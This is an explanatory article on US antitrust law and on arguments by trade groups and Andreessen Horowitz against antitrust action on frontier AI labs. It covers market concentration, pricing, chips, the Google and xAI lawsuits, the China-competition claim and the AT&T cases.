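# Industry and "Little Tech" arguments against antitrust action on frontier AI

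## What antitrust action on AI companies means, and who opposes it

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, forbids rivals from colluding and dominant companies from shutting rivals out. It also lets the government stop mergers that would leave customers with too little choice. "Antitrust action" covers any use of this law by a government or a private plaintiff, from a merger review to a lawsuit or a break-up, and people who argue about it often have different uses in mind. In the 2020s, American officials, campaigners and private plaintiffs began to ask how the law should apply to artificial intelligence, especially to frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Technology trade groups and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz oppose most antitrust action in this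 field, and some of the labs have asked for relief from one part of the law.

### What the law forbids

US antitrust action rests mainly on three federal statutes: the Sherman Act of 1890, the Clayton Act of 1914, and the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which created the FTC. According to the FTC's overview of the statutes, Congress banned harmful practices in general terms and left courts to decide which conduct is illegal based on the facts of each case.

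Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would prohibit two people from forming a partnership, so the Supreme Court long ago limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. For most agreements, courts consider the circumstances and likely effects. A few kinds are illegal regardless of the justification, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or rig bids. The Justice Department can prosecute clear violations as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company, sometimes more, and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

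Section 2 deals with monopolisation, which a single company can commit alone. The FTC says a company may legally hold a monopoly, charge high prices and compete aggressively to gain that position. It breaks the law only if it gains or keeps its monopoly by unreasonable methods, such as excluding competitors. *Single Firm Conduct*, a legal text that covers energy companies, gives the test that courts apply. The plaintiff must show that the company has monopoly power in a relevant market, and that it acquired or maintained that power wilfully and not through business skill, a superior product or historical accident. A lab that came to dominate because its models were better than anyone else's would not have broken this law.

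Monopoly power is strong, lasting market power, the ability to raise prices or lower quality for a sustained time without losing so many customers that the change becomes unprofitable. Courts usually assess this ability indirectly, by defining a relevant market, meaning the products that customers treat as substitutes, and then determining the company's share of it. The Department of Justice stated the conventional test in a 2008 report, which it withdrew the next year as too cautious about enforcement. The test requires a high share of a relevant market and barriers to entry that let the company keep using its power for an appreciable period. A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that newcomers face but established companies do not, or no longer do.

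Market share alone is weak evidence of market power. A company with most of the sales in a market has little power over its customers if rivals could quickly serve them at almost no extra cost, which is often true of software. The share also depends on how the court defines the market. OpenAI's share of paid chatbot subscriptions would differ from its share of all language model use, including models that businesses download and run on their own machines, and a case could depend on which figure the judge accepts.

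The legal standard for challenging a merger is lower than for proving monopolisation. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits an acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly", so an agency can act before any harm has happened and without proving that the buyer is already a monopolist. Since 1976 companies have had to notify the government of large mergers in advance. The Clayton Act also lets private parties sue for three times their losses and ask for a court order against the illegal conduct. In a monopolisation case they must show that the loss of competition harmed them, not merely that the defendant's conduct did.

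If the plaintiff wins, the court chooses a remedy. A structural remedy changes what a company owns, through a break-up or the forced sale of a division. A conduct remedy changes how the company behaves, for example by banning exclusive contracts or making it share data with rivals. A break-up divides one company into several and relies on competition among them to control prices and service. Public-utility regulation instead accepts a single supplier, often with the exclusive right to serve a territory, and has a government commission oversee it, as American states have traditionally done with electricity.

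### Labs, technology giants and the deals between them

Antitrust action on AI can have three different targets: the frontier labs themselves, the large technology companies that also build AI, and the deals that tie those companies to the labs. Public debate often treats them as one, partly because some companies fit more than one description. Google, for example, sells search advertising and cloud computing, owns Google DeepMind and holds a stake in Anthropic. Gail Slater, former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has warned that AI could raise nearly every classic antitrust issue at once. But the example *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) quotes from her is a dominant cloud provider that favours its own AI products. That complaint is about a large technology company and would not justify a case against a lab that owns no cloud.

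The labs have met antitrust law mainly through private lawsuits. In August 2025 Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that the deal to put ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out rival chatbots. On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the chatbots' makers, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (xAI's newer name) and Google, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the companies agreed to slow down AI development. They allege that this happened largely in public on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three endorsed it. Because the complaint is about cooperation between rivals, it does not depend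 on any of the companies being too big. The alleged harm to subscribers is lower quality, because the products would improve more slowly than they would under competition.

The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the labs, but as a consumer-protection matter rather than a monopoly case. It confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had opened an inquiry that summer into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* describes its subject as the risk that the technology poses to consumers. Stanciuc's (2026) *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* reports that the agency demanded records on safety incidents from the two labs in October. The statute behind the agency's work bans both "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and an inquiry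 into dangerous products falls under the second ban.

Large technology companies have a much longer record in court. Two federal judges have found Google to be an illegal monopolist, one in online search and the other in advertising technology, but neither broke the company up (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*). In November 2025, the FTC lost its case against Meta over the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. These suits began over older businesses rather than AI models.

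The active competition inquiries closest to AI concern chips. The FTC is reportedly looking at Arm, which licenses processor designs to other chipmakers and has begun competing with them in data-centre chips. The Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, for years, beginning under President Biden and continuing under President Trump. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models, for $12.9 billion. The department is reviewing that purchase alongside its broader inquiry, Hess (2026) reports in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*. Officials are asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*,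 a Chinese-language account of the same Reuters reporting by 鲍, adds that officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips on condition that they bought its networking equipment too. An inquiry is not proof of wrongdoing, and Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to other suppliers' chips.

Regulators have studied deals between large technology companies and AI labs more than they have litigated them. In January 2025 the FTC (2025) issued a staff report on the partnerships and investments that link the largest cloud providers, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, to AI developers. The most important are Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Such reports present facts without accusations. The Justice Department went further in the Google search case. In November 2024 it proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies,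 which would have included Anthropic, but it dropped the demand in March 2025. The department's questions about Nvidia also cover its investments, which include stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, though no reporting so far indicates that it has singled out those two.

No US agency had sought to break up a frontier lab by early December 2026, so much of the opposition to antitrust action on the labs is to possible future action. The ongoing cases under debate are mostly about the labs' suppliers, investors and owners.

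### The opponents and their interests

Two trade associations have publicly stated the industry's view. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) told the Justice Department in 2024 that its members employ more than 1.6 million people and invest over $100 billion in research and development. *Comment for the Record* (Hedger, 2025), written by NetChoice's director of policy, describes NetChoice as an association of "leading internet businesses". Amazon, Google and Meta have been members of both associations. All three build large AI models, and Amazon and Google also fund Anthropic. Both associations opposed the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products.

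Their positions on AI fall short of general opposition to antitrust law. CCIA told the department that new legislative or regulatory intervention on competition in generative AI "would be premature", and it attached a study it had commissioned from the consultancy Copenhagen Economics. CCIA did not ask Congress to weaken the Sherman Act, and it wrote that new rules might be appropriate if the department later found problems that existing antitrust law could not reach. Hedger's comment, sent to the White House science office in October 2025, mentions antitrust only in passing, as one sign of what he calls the Biden administration's "rather aggressive stance" towards technology companies. Neither filing argues against breaking up a frontier lab, which no one in government had proposed.

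Lab leaders have said less about antitrust action than the debate might suggest. A company can call its market competitive, or want freedom to cooperate with rivals, without taking a position on remedies such as break-ups. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Both statements, quoted in Fortune, concern section 1 and agreements between competitors. Neither man discusses monopolisation or structural remedies in them, so they are not evidence that either opposes break-ups.

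Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is the most outspoken of the opponents and has the most complicated interests. *The Little Tech Agenda*, which Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) published under their own names on 5 July 2024, sets out the firm's political programme. "Little Tech" is their term for technology startups, as opposed to "Big Tech incumbents", which are established companies with strong positions in their markets. The firm said it would support politicians who support Little Tech, oppose those who oppose it and work with those in between, whatever their party. It also complained that regulators block large companies from buying startups. A venture capital firm buys stakes in young companies and gets its money back when they list on the stock market or when a larger company acquires them, so merger policy directly affects its returns.

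Not all of Andreessen Horowitz's investments are in small companies. The firm has bought shares in OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral AI, as well as in many companies that build products on other companies' models. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveys eighteen of the firm's most controversial investments for The Midas Project, a group critical of the industry. One is Doublespeed, which runs networks of fake social media accounts for advertisers and received $1 million from the firm in October 2025. Johnston also reports that the firm helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws. The super PAC's money concerns AI regulation in general, and Johnston does not tie it to antitrust.

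Marc Andreessen also sits on the board of Meta, one of the incumbents that the Little Tech agenda opposes. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), a hostile commentary published that June, says he has held the seat for many years and treats it as a reason to doubt the whole agenda. He does have a conflict of interest, because a Meta director owes duties to Meta's shareholders, and a policy that makes it easier for large companies to buy startups benefits Meta as well as the sellers. That conflict does not show that his firm's arguments are false or that it wants no enforcement. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, previously worked at Meta for more than eight years. In an interview published as *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda* (Frazier, Perault and Patja, 2025), he said that antitrust law contains no exception for AI, and that robust enforcement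 of existing law protects consumers better than regulating how companies build models.

These opponents share a set of arguments more than a single position. They argue that AI markets are already competitive, so enforcers have no competition problem to solve. They also argue that enforcement would help China and deprive startups of buyers, and that regulation is what entrenches incumbents, because large companies can bear it, and even shape it, more easily than small ones.

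## The claim that the AI market is already competitive

The argument that AI companies already compete hard enough has four premises: many firms have entered the market; leadership changes often and prices fall; no firm controls an input that its rivals need; and existing law can handle any problem that appears later, so new intervention would be premature. CCIA made all four points to the Justice Department in July 2024, after the department asked for comments on competition in AI.

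CCIA counted 13 generative AI startups that had reached a $1 billion valuation by May 2023. It also counted more than 250 foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) released by 94 companies since 2018. About 57% of these had an open licence. CCIA reasoned that open models lower barriers to entry because a newcomer can adapt one instead of paying to train its own. It added that small models were becoming good enough to compete with large ones and that developers had trained well-known models such as GPT-3 on public data.

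Most of these figures come from *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Abecasis, De Michiel and colleagues, 2024), the Copenhagen Economics study attached to the filing. The study found "no evident signs of immediate competition concerns", but its conclusions were more guarded than CCIA's. It warned that a large cloud company could use a partnership to control a startup or gain exclusive access to its technology, and that companies could shut out rivals by building AI into products that people already use. CCIA Europe's *Competition in Generative AI* (2024) repeated the warning about partnerships to the European Commission that March, but CCIA's letter to the Justice Department four months later omitted it.

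### How many competitors there are depends on the market

A count of companies gives one with a hundred million users the same weight as one with none. Antitrust agencies therefore measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. A market of 94 companies with equal shares would score about 106. Four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% would score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. Adding ninety tiny companies to those four would barely change the score.

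The 2023 Merger Guidelines of the Justice Department and the FTC classify a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. They presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, confirmed in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect under the Trump administration.

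Applying the index requires first deciding which products belong in the market. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, told the Justice Department that AI is not a single market, and that some AI products compete with products that contain no AI, as a translation model might compete with human translators. The usual test is whether a single seller of everything in the proposed market could profitably raise its prices by about 5%. If the seller would lose too many customers to other products, the proposed market is too narrow. Their objection can help the labs, since a wider market means smaller shares. But it also undermines CCIA's count, because many of the 250 models do different jobs and do not compete with one another.

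The markets for business and consumer use both look highly concentrated, but a different company leads each. For business spending on access to language models, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone give an index of 2,770. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic and based its estimate partly on a survey, so the exact shares may be inaccurate, but the index would remain above 1,800 even if each were several points lower. For consumer use, the analytics company Similarweb put ChatGPT at about 65% of visits to generative AI websites in January 2026 and Google's Gemini at about 21%, which gives an index above 4,600. Web visits leave out phone apps and assistants built into other software, and they do not measure revenue.

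### Falling prices and changing leaders

High concentration would matter less if leaders could not keep their positions, and the industry has good evidence on this point. Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. ChatGPT's share of chatbot web visits fell from about 87% to about 65% in the year to January 2026. A company that loses nearly half its share in two years does not seem to have lasting power over its customers. In both markets, though, most of the gains went to another of the same few companies.

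Customers switch suppliers less often than these movements suggest. In a Menlo survey published in mid-2025, only 11% of businesses building on language models had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Market shares can still shift quickly in a growing market, because new customers choose differently from old ones and existing customers add a second supplier without dropping the first. The labs have to compete for new business, but the survey gives less reason to think that a company with established systems would leave over a modest price rise.

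Prices for a given level of ability have fallen fast. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. The best models have become cheaper too. In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 per million input tokens, a third of the price of the previous Opus model.

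Falling prices alone do not prove competition, because a monopolist also cuts its price when its costs fall. Suppose demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and reaches zero at $20. The most profitable price for a monopolist is halfway between $20 and its cost per unit. If that cost falls from $8 to $2, the monopolist cuts its price from $14 to $11, and its margin grows from $6 to $9. Under strong competition, the price would fall to about $2. An economist would need to know what it costs the labs to serve their customers to tell the two cases apart, but the labs do not publish that in enough detail.

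Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put a firmer limit on prices. Manne and colleagues quote Susan Athey, a former chief economist of the Antitrust Division, who said that two or three good enough open models might be sufficient to constrain companies that sell closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure of ability, it estimated an average gap of about three months. A lab that overcharges for routine work therefore risks losing it to a free model that is only slightly behind the frontier. Open models constrain prices less for tasks that only the newest models can do, and even a lead of a few months can be very valuable if a lab keeps renewing it.

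### Chips, cloud computing and the cost of training

CCIA was probably right about data. Manne and colleagues point out that Google, Meta and Amazon had far more data than OpenAI, yet ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot. CCIA's claim about computing power is harder to support. It wrote that progress in small models suggested limited hardware was not a significant barrier to entry. But Abecasis and colleagues, whose work it cited, described the processors used for training as "in short supply" and said it was uncertain whether inputs would become harder to obtain.

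Nvidia's position has since grown stronger. *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment*, by the European think tank cep, puts its share of the market for graphics processors used in AI at up to 92%. That market excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which Anthropic also uses. These chips give some labs an alternative to Nvidia, but Google and Amazon also build competing models.

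The FTC's January 2025 staff report on cloud partnerships gives examples of that dependence. Staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity in the labs and, in some cases, a share of revenue. Some had rights to be consulted or to exercise a degree of control, and some had exclusive rights. The labs had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services, and the partners shared sensitive technical and business information. Staff warned that such terms could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, and more expensive for a lab to switch suppliers.

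The report did not find that any of these terms had harmed competition, and some have loosened. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025. OpenAI committed that October to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and in November it signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon. The large labs can now make several suppliers compete for their business. A startup without contracts on that scale has much less bargaining power, so this competition is only weak evidence that newcomers have access to inputs.

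Training costs may be a larger barrier than any contract. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A developer pays this cost once, however many customers it has. Spread over 100 million paying customers, $1 billion comes to $10 each, compared with $100 each over 10 million, so the larger company can charge less and still recover its investment. *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, found "fierce competition" among the leading players but also significant economies of scale and scope (savings from producing more of one product and from producing several products together), which could lead to greater concentration later. The paper also examined the risk that the market would tip, meaning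 that one company's lead would become self-reinforcing until rivals could no longer catch up.

Running a model also costs money, which limits the advantage of size. Abecasis and colleagues gave the example of a question that cost €0.01 for a Mistral model to answer. That is a small sum, but the total grows with every question, whereas an extra copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing.

Investors have been willing to fund entrants. Abecasis and colleagues took the €20 billion of venture capital that went into generative AI in 2023 as a sign that investors believed the market was competitive, and cep reports that AI startups of all kinds raised $192.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. But investors also pay high prices for companies they expect to dominate. Large funding rounds show that some newcomers can afford to enter, but the market may not stay competitive afterward.

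### Whether existing law is enough

CCIA's press release advised the Justice Department to "keep watch for now". Eight days later, the heads of the American, British and EU competition authorities were more worried. In *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024) named three risks: concentrated control of key inputs, the extension of existing market power into AI, and partnerships that let large companies steer competition in their favour. They too proposed relying on existing powers, so the two sides disagreed more about how soon to act than about whether new law was needed.

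The Google search case is the best available test of how existing law works when AI changes a market. Judge Amit Mehta based his August 2024 ruling against Google largely on its payments to Apple and others to make it the default search engine. By the time he decided on remedies, in September 2025, millions of people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote. He found that AI companies were better placed, financially and technologically, to challenge Google than almost any search company had been for decades. Partly for this reason, he was cautious about remedies, refusing to make Google sell its Chrome browser and letting it keep paying for default placement.

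Mehta also treated AI as a market that Google might come to dominate by the same methods. His order bans exclusive distribution contracts for the Gemini app as well as for search, and requires Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. The ruling therefore only partly supports the industry's claim. Mehta found that chatbots had begun to compete with search, but that doesn't show that chatbot makers compete enough with one another.

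Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it won its position by "competition on the merits", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Federal enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the verdict but reverse the decision to let Google pay to be the default. The states say that Google otherwise stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

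The department filed the case in October 2020, so more than six years will have passed before the appeals court rules. That delay is the main problem with the advice to wait. Existing law did reach Google's conduct, but the leader in an AI market can change within two years, and a remedy that takes six may come too late to help the companies that were shut out. Such rapid change also supports CCIA's argument for restraint, because a court that bases its decision on last year's market may restrain a company that has already lost its lead.

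### xAI's lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI

The frontier lab xAI has told a court that the market is not open. In a suit over the deal that put ChatGPT on the iPhone, xAI and X alleged that ChatGPT had at least 80% of the market for generative AI chatbots and that the deal helped to keep it there. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI mocks Musk's math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* (2025), they claimed that the deal gave OpenAI exclusive access to billions of users' prompts, which it could use as training data. The alleged barrier is to reaching customers, and new models would not remove it, because a startup's excellent chatbot could still lose to one that comes with the phone.

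Apple and OpenAI replied that their agreement was never exclusive. In January 2026 Apple announced that it would base the next version of its assistant, Siri, on Google's Gemini models. This fits their defence, but it also means the place on the iPhone went to another of the largest technology companies. xAI's history counts against its claim as well. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and within about two years it was building models that competed with the best. Manne and colleagues had listed it among the companies whose free models kept the market open.

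Judge Mark Pittman let the case go ahead in late 2025 but said his order was not a judgment on its merits, according to CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*. On 14 September 2026 Musk's companies moved to drop their claims against Apple. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that they had reached a confidential settlement and that the court has refused to let OpenAI see the terms because it considers them irrelevant to the remaining claims. A jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Reuters reporting. If the jury has to decide whether chatbots form their own market and whether OpenAI has monopoly power in it, its verdict will be the first on those questions.

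The European Union's Digital Markets Act could cover this kind of conduct without a monopoly trial. It sets duties in advance for the largest platforms and lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate. Constantin (2026) notes in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* that the European Commission has never applied the act to a virtual assistant, and in April 2026 the Commission said it saw no need to amend the act for AI.

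### Market power among a few labs

Economists disagree about how many competitors a market needs, because the answer depends on how companies compete. If rivals sell identical products and customers always buy the cheapest, two companies can be enough to bring the price down to cost. If each company instead first decides how much to produce, as in the model the French economist Augustin Cournot published in 1838, concentration raises prices. In that model, the average margin as a fraction of the price equals the concentration index, on a scale from 0 to 1, divided by the elasticity of demand (the percentage fall in sales after a 1% price rise). With an elasticity of 2, an index of 3,000 (0.30 on this scale) implies an average margin of 15%. With 94 companies of equal size, the margin is about 0.5%.

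AI fits neither model exactly. For many tasks, chatbots are close substitutes for one another, which favours low prices. But the supply of chips limits how much any lab can sell, which makes Cournot's model more relevant. A margin also doesn't prove harm, because a lab that charged only the cost of answering each question would never recover its training costs.

Rivalry among a few labs is a strong defence against the charge that one of them has a monopoly, at least in the market for business access, where no company has half of the spending, but it does little to justify a merger between them. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares. If the companies with 27% and 21% of business spending merged, the index would rise by 1,134 points, more than eleven times the increase at which the guidelines presume harm. Rivalry today also does little to stop the labs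 from agreeing not to compete. Three companies with 88% of the spending could control most of the market by agreeing among themselves, which 94 equal competitors would find very hard to do.

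## The claims that enforcement would help China and hurt startups

Opponents of antitrust action predict that it would cause American companies to lose ground to Chinese ones. They also predict that startups would lose large companies as potential buyers, and with them the investment that comes from people hoping for a sale.

NetChoice's *Trading Innovation for Control*, an essay on the Justice Department's case against Google, describes China as "neck-and-neck with us in the critical AI race" and warns against a break-up that would "kneecap our own champions". NetChoice's *Importing Failure* similarly says the American Innovation and Choice Online Act would favour "state-backed Chinese competitors who face no equivalent constraint".

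The U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026) would limit how far the largest platforms may favour their own products. It would also stop them from using small businesses' private data to copy them, or making access to the platform depend on buying something else. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice*, it covers only platforms with at least $175 billion in average annual revenue and a reach of about a third of American households or users. OpenAI and Anthropic are too small, so the bill would affect frontier AI mainly through Google and other platform owners. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee on 10 June 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

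Even if the United States and China are rivals in AI, the argument that enforcement would help China works only if the American lead is small enough to lose, important enough to protect, and dependent on the size of particular companies. Enforcement must also reduce innovation at those companies by more than it increases innovation elsewhere, and Chinese companies must be free of comparable restraints.

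Technology companies' allies made the same argument before the current AI boom. In September 2021, twelve former national security officials, including the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, asked House leaders to delay a package of antitrust bills because it could help China. Politico reported that all twelve had ties to large technology companies or to organisations those companies fund. In NetChoice's *Tech's allies say antitrust reform would help China*, the association's vice-president, Carl Szabo, says it was "definitely making lawmakers aware of this clear threat". The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an earlier version of the Grassley–Klobuchar bill by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) attributes the failure of recent versions partly to the industry's campaign.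 Chinese models closed much of the gap with American ones even though the proposed restrictions on American platforms never took effect.

### How far ahead American models are

Most recent estimates put the American lead at four to eight months. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in May 2026. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

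It is harder to say how close Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, is to the best American models. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, because it beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). But British and American government testers found it far behind in hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test on 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code it chose, which the best American models did about 20 times.

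The gap looks smaller when measured by scores. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts it at 2.7%, down from 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). That is compatible with a half-year lag, because the best models score similarly on many tests. NetChoice is right that the lead is narrow, but "neck-and-neck" overstates how close the race is.

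How much a lead of several months matters depends on what the two countries are competing for. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House committee on China, said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI widely in manufacturing, healthcare and other sectors, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. In that case, price and availability may matter more than having the best model. Williams (2026) suggests in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the United States, which has bet on frontier models, could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. If so, competition that lowers the price of American models would help the United States.

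The size of the gap also has causes unrelated to antitrust law. Z.ai missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a more capable model's answers). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power, which a US rule restricted on 19 November. Both accounts come from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking.

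Distillation complicates the prediction that enforcement would help China, because a lab that learns from a rival's models has less to copy when the rival slows down. If an antitrust remedy delayed an American lab by three months, a Chinese lab that did its own research could gain the full three months, but one that relied on the American lab's models might gain much less.

### Whether the lead depends on a few large companies

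Frontier training requires unusual scale. If a single training run costs more than $1 billion, a country with fifty small labs might not have one that could afford it. This is the best argument against having many small AI companies in place of a few large ones.

Catching up takes far less computing than staying in front. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, and that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴, roughly 120 times fewer, to train Kimi K2 Thinking. The two 2025 models scored 147.4 and 145.1 on Epoch AI's capability index, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch AI labels the Grok estimate speculative. Moonshot also released its model four months later, so it could learn from what others had already discovered. A country that wants to stay in front may still need the larger amount of computing.

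China has also closed much of the gap without relying on one or two national champions. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. Stanford counted $285.9 billion in private AI investment in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out state funding, so they understate China's spending.

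Whether enforcement would reduce the scale of training depends on the remedy. Forcing Google to sell its Chrome browser would leave Google DeepMind's computing clusters intact, though it could reduce the profits that pay for them. Splitting a lab's chips and researchers between two successor companies would be much more disruptive, and the argument from scale is a strong objection to it. But no US agency has sought that remedy. Judges have refused to order even the sale of Google's other businesses, most recently its advertising technology business in September 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

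Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, argues that monopolies weaken national competitiveness. In a March 2024 speech at the Carnegie Endowment, she recalled that the government had sued AT&T and IBM despite fears of foreign competition, and she cited Boeing as an example of what happens when a country protects a national champion. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, she wrote in the New York Times that the United States would stay ahead by promoting competition at home. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had argued in 2023 that companies used talk of an arms race with China to resist regulation. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project also disputes that protecting large technology companies makes the country stronger. However, Boeing's troubles have many causes, and a few well-chosen examples cannot show how enforcement affects innovation in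 general.

### What two cases against the Bell System did to innovation

Economists have studied two antitrust cases against AT&T, whose Bell System dominated American telephone service. In one, the Justice Department sued in 1949, and AT&T settled in 1956 by agreeing to license its existing patents without royalties. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler and colleagues measured how often later patents cited the 7,820 patents the settlement covered. They compared this with how often later patents cited other companies' similar patents from the same years. A citation indicates that a new invention builds on an old one.

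After the settlement, other companies' citations to the Bell patents rose by about 17% relative to the comparison group, and young and small companies accounted for much of the increase. The study found no effect within telecommunications, where Bell could still keep competitors out. Rivals would likewise gain little from a court order making an AI company share its technology if that company also controlled the only practical way to reach customers.

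The second case ended in 1984, when AT&T gave up its local telephone companies but kept long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and Bell Labs. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that American inventors' telecommunications patents increased by 19%, that companies outside the Bell System drove the increase, and that the range of inventions widened. So the industry cannot assume that a break-up always reduces innovation overall.

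Neither case is a close match for frontier AI. Bell was a regulated monopoly, whereas the frontier labs compete with one another. The gains from enforcement came from opening markets that Bell had closed, and a court could not expect similar gains where no company was shutting rivals out. Labs also rely more on secrecy than on patents. Moreover, patent counts do not measure a country's position in world markets, and American innovation could rise while a leading American manufacturer declined. Robert Atkinson, then president of a technology policy think tank, argued in *Who Lost Lucent?* (2020) that the break-up contributed to the decline of the American telecommunications equipment industry. AT&T spun off Lucent, its equipment manufacturer, in 1996, and Lucent merged with a French company in 2006.

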